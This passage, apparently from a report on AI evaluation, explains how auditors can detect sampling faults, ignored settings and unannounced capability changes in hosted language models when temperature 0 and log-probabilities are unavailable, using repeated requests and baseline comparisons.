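The loss of temperature 0 and log-probabilities makes sampling faults much harder for an auditor to detect. With both, an auditor could catch, from a single reply, a fault like the one that dropped Claude's most probable token, by finding a chosen token with a clearly lower probability than an alternative. Without them, the auditor has to collect many replies and compare them with a baseline from when the server was working correctly.

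Repeated requests can partly replace log-probabilities. If a model must answer yes or no, the share of "yes" replies estimates the probability of "yes". An estimate with a standard error of one percentage point takes up to 2,500 requests. If an answer appears on average once in 1,000 replies, an auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With a reasoning model, the auditor would need many replies even when log-probabilities are available, because a log-probability describes the answer after one particular chain of reasoning, and another run may produce a different chain.

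These estimates describe the distribution after truncation. If the model gives a harmful continuation a probability of 4% and a harmless one 96%, a server with top-p fixed at 0.95 never produces the harmful one. That is the correct result for an audit of the product, and fixed settings make the audit easier because there is only one combination to test. But research into what the model has learned, or what it might do if someone ran the weights with another sampler, needs the distribution before truncation.

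Settings that a server silently ignores can produce false findings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, accepts a temperature in requests to Claude Sonnet 5, but the setting has no effect, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher who compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 this way would get three samples from the same distribution, and might conclude that temperature doesn't matter. An error message would have prevented the mistake. Without one, the researcher can test the setting first by requesting a random number between 1 and 100 fifty times at temperature 0. If the answers vary as much as they do without the setting, the server is probably ignoring it.

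Outsiders also need a way to notice changes that a provider doesn't announce. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed course after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Whatever mechanism those limits used, the case shows that evaluators can't assume a model's published name and settings fully describe what the provider is running.

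Giving vetted auditors more control over sampling than ordinary customers have would avoid most of these problems without reopening the settings to everyone. Anthropic already checks organisations before letting them use Claude Mythos 5.2, but it restricts the sampling settings even for those that pass, just as it does on Claude Fable 5.2.
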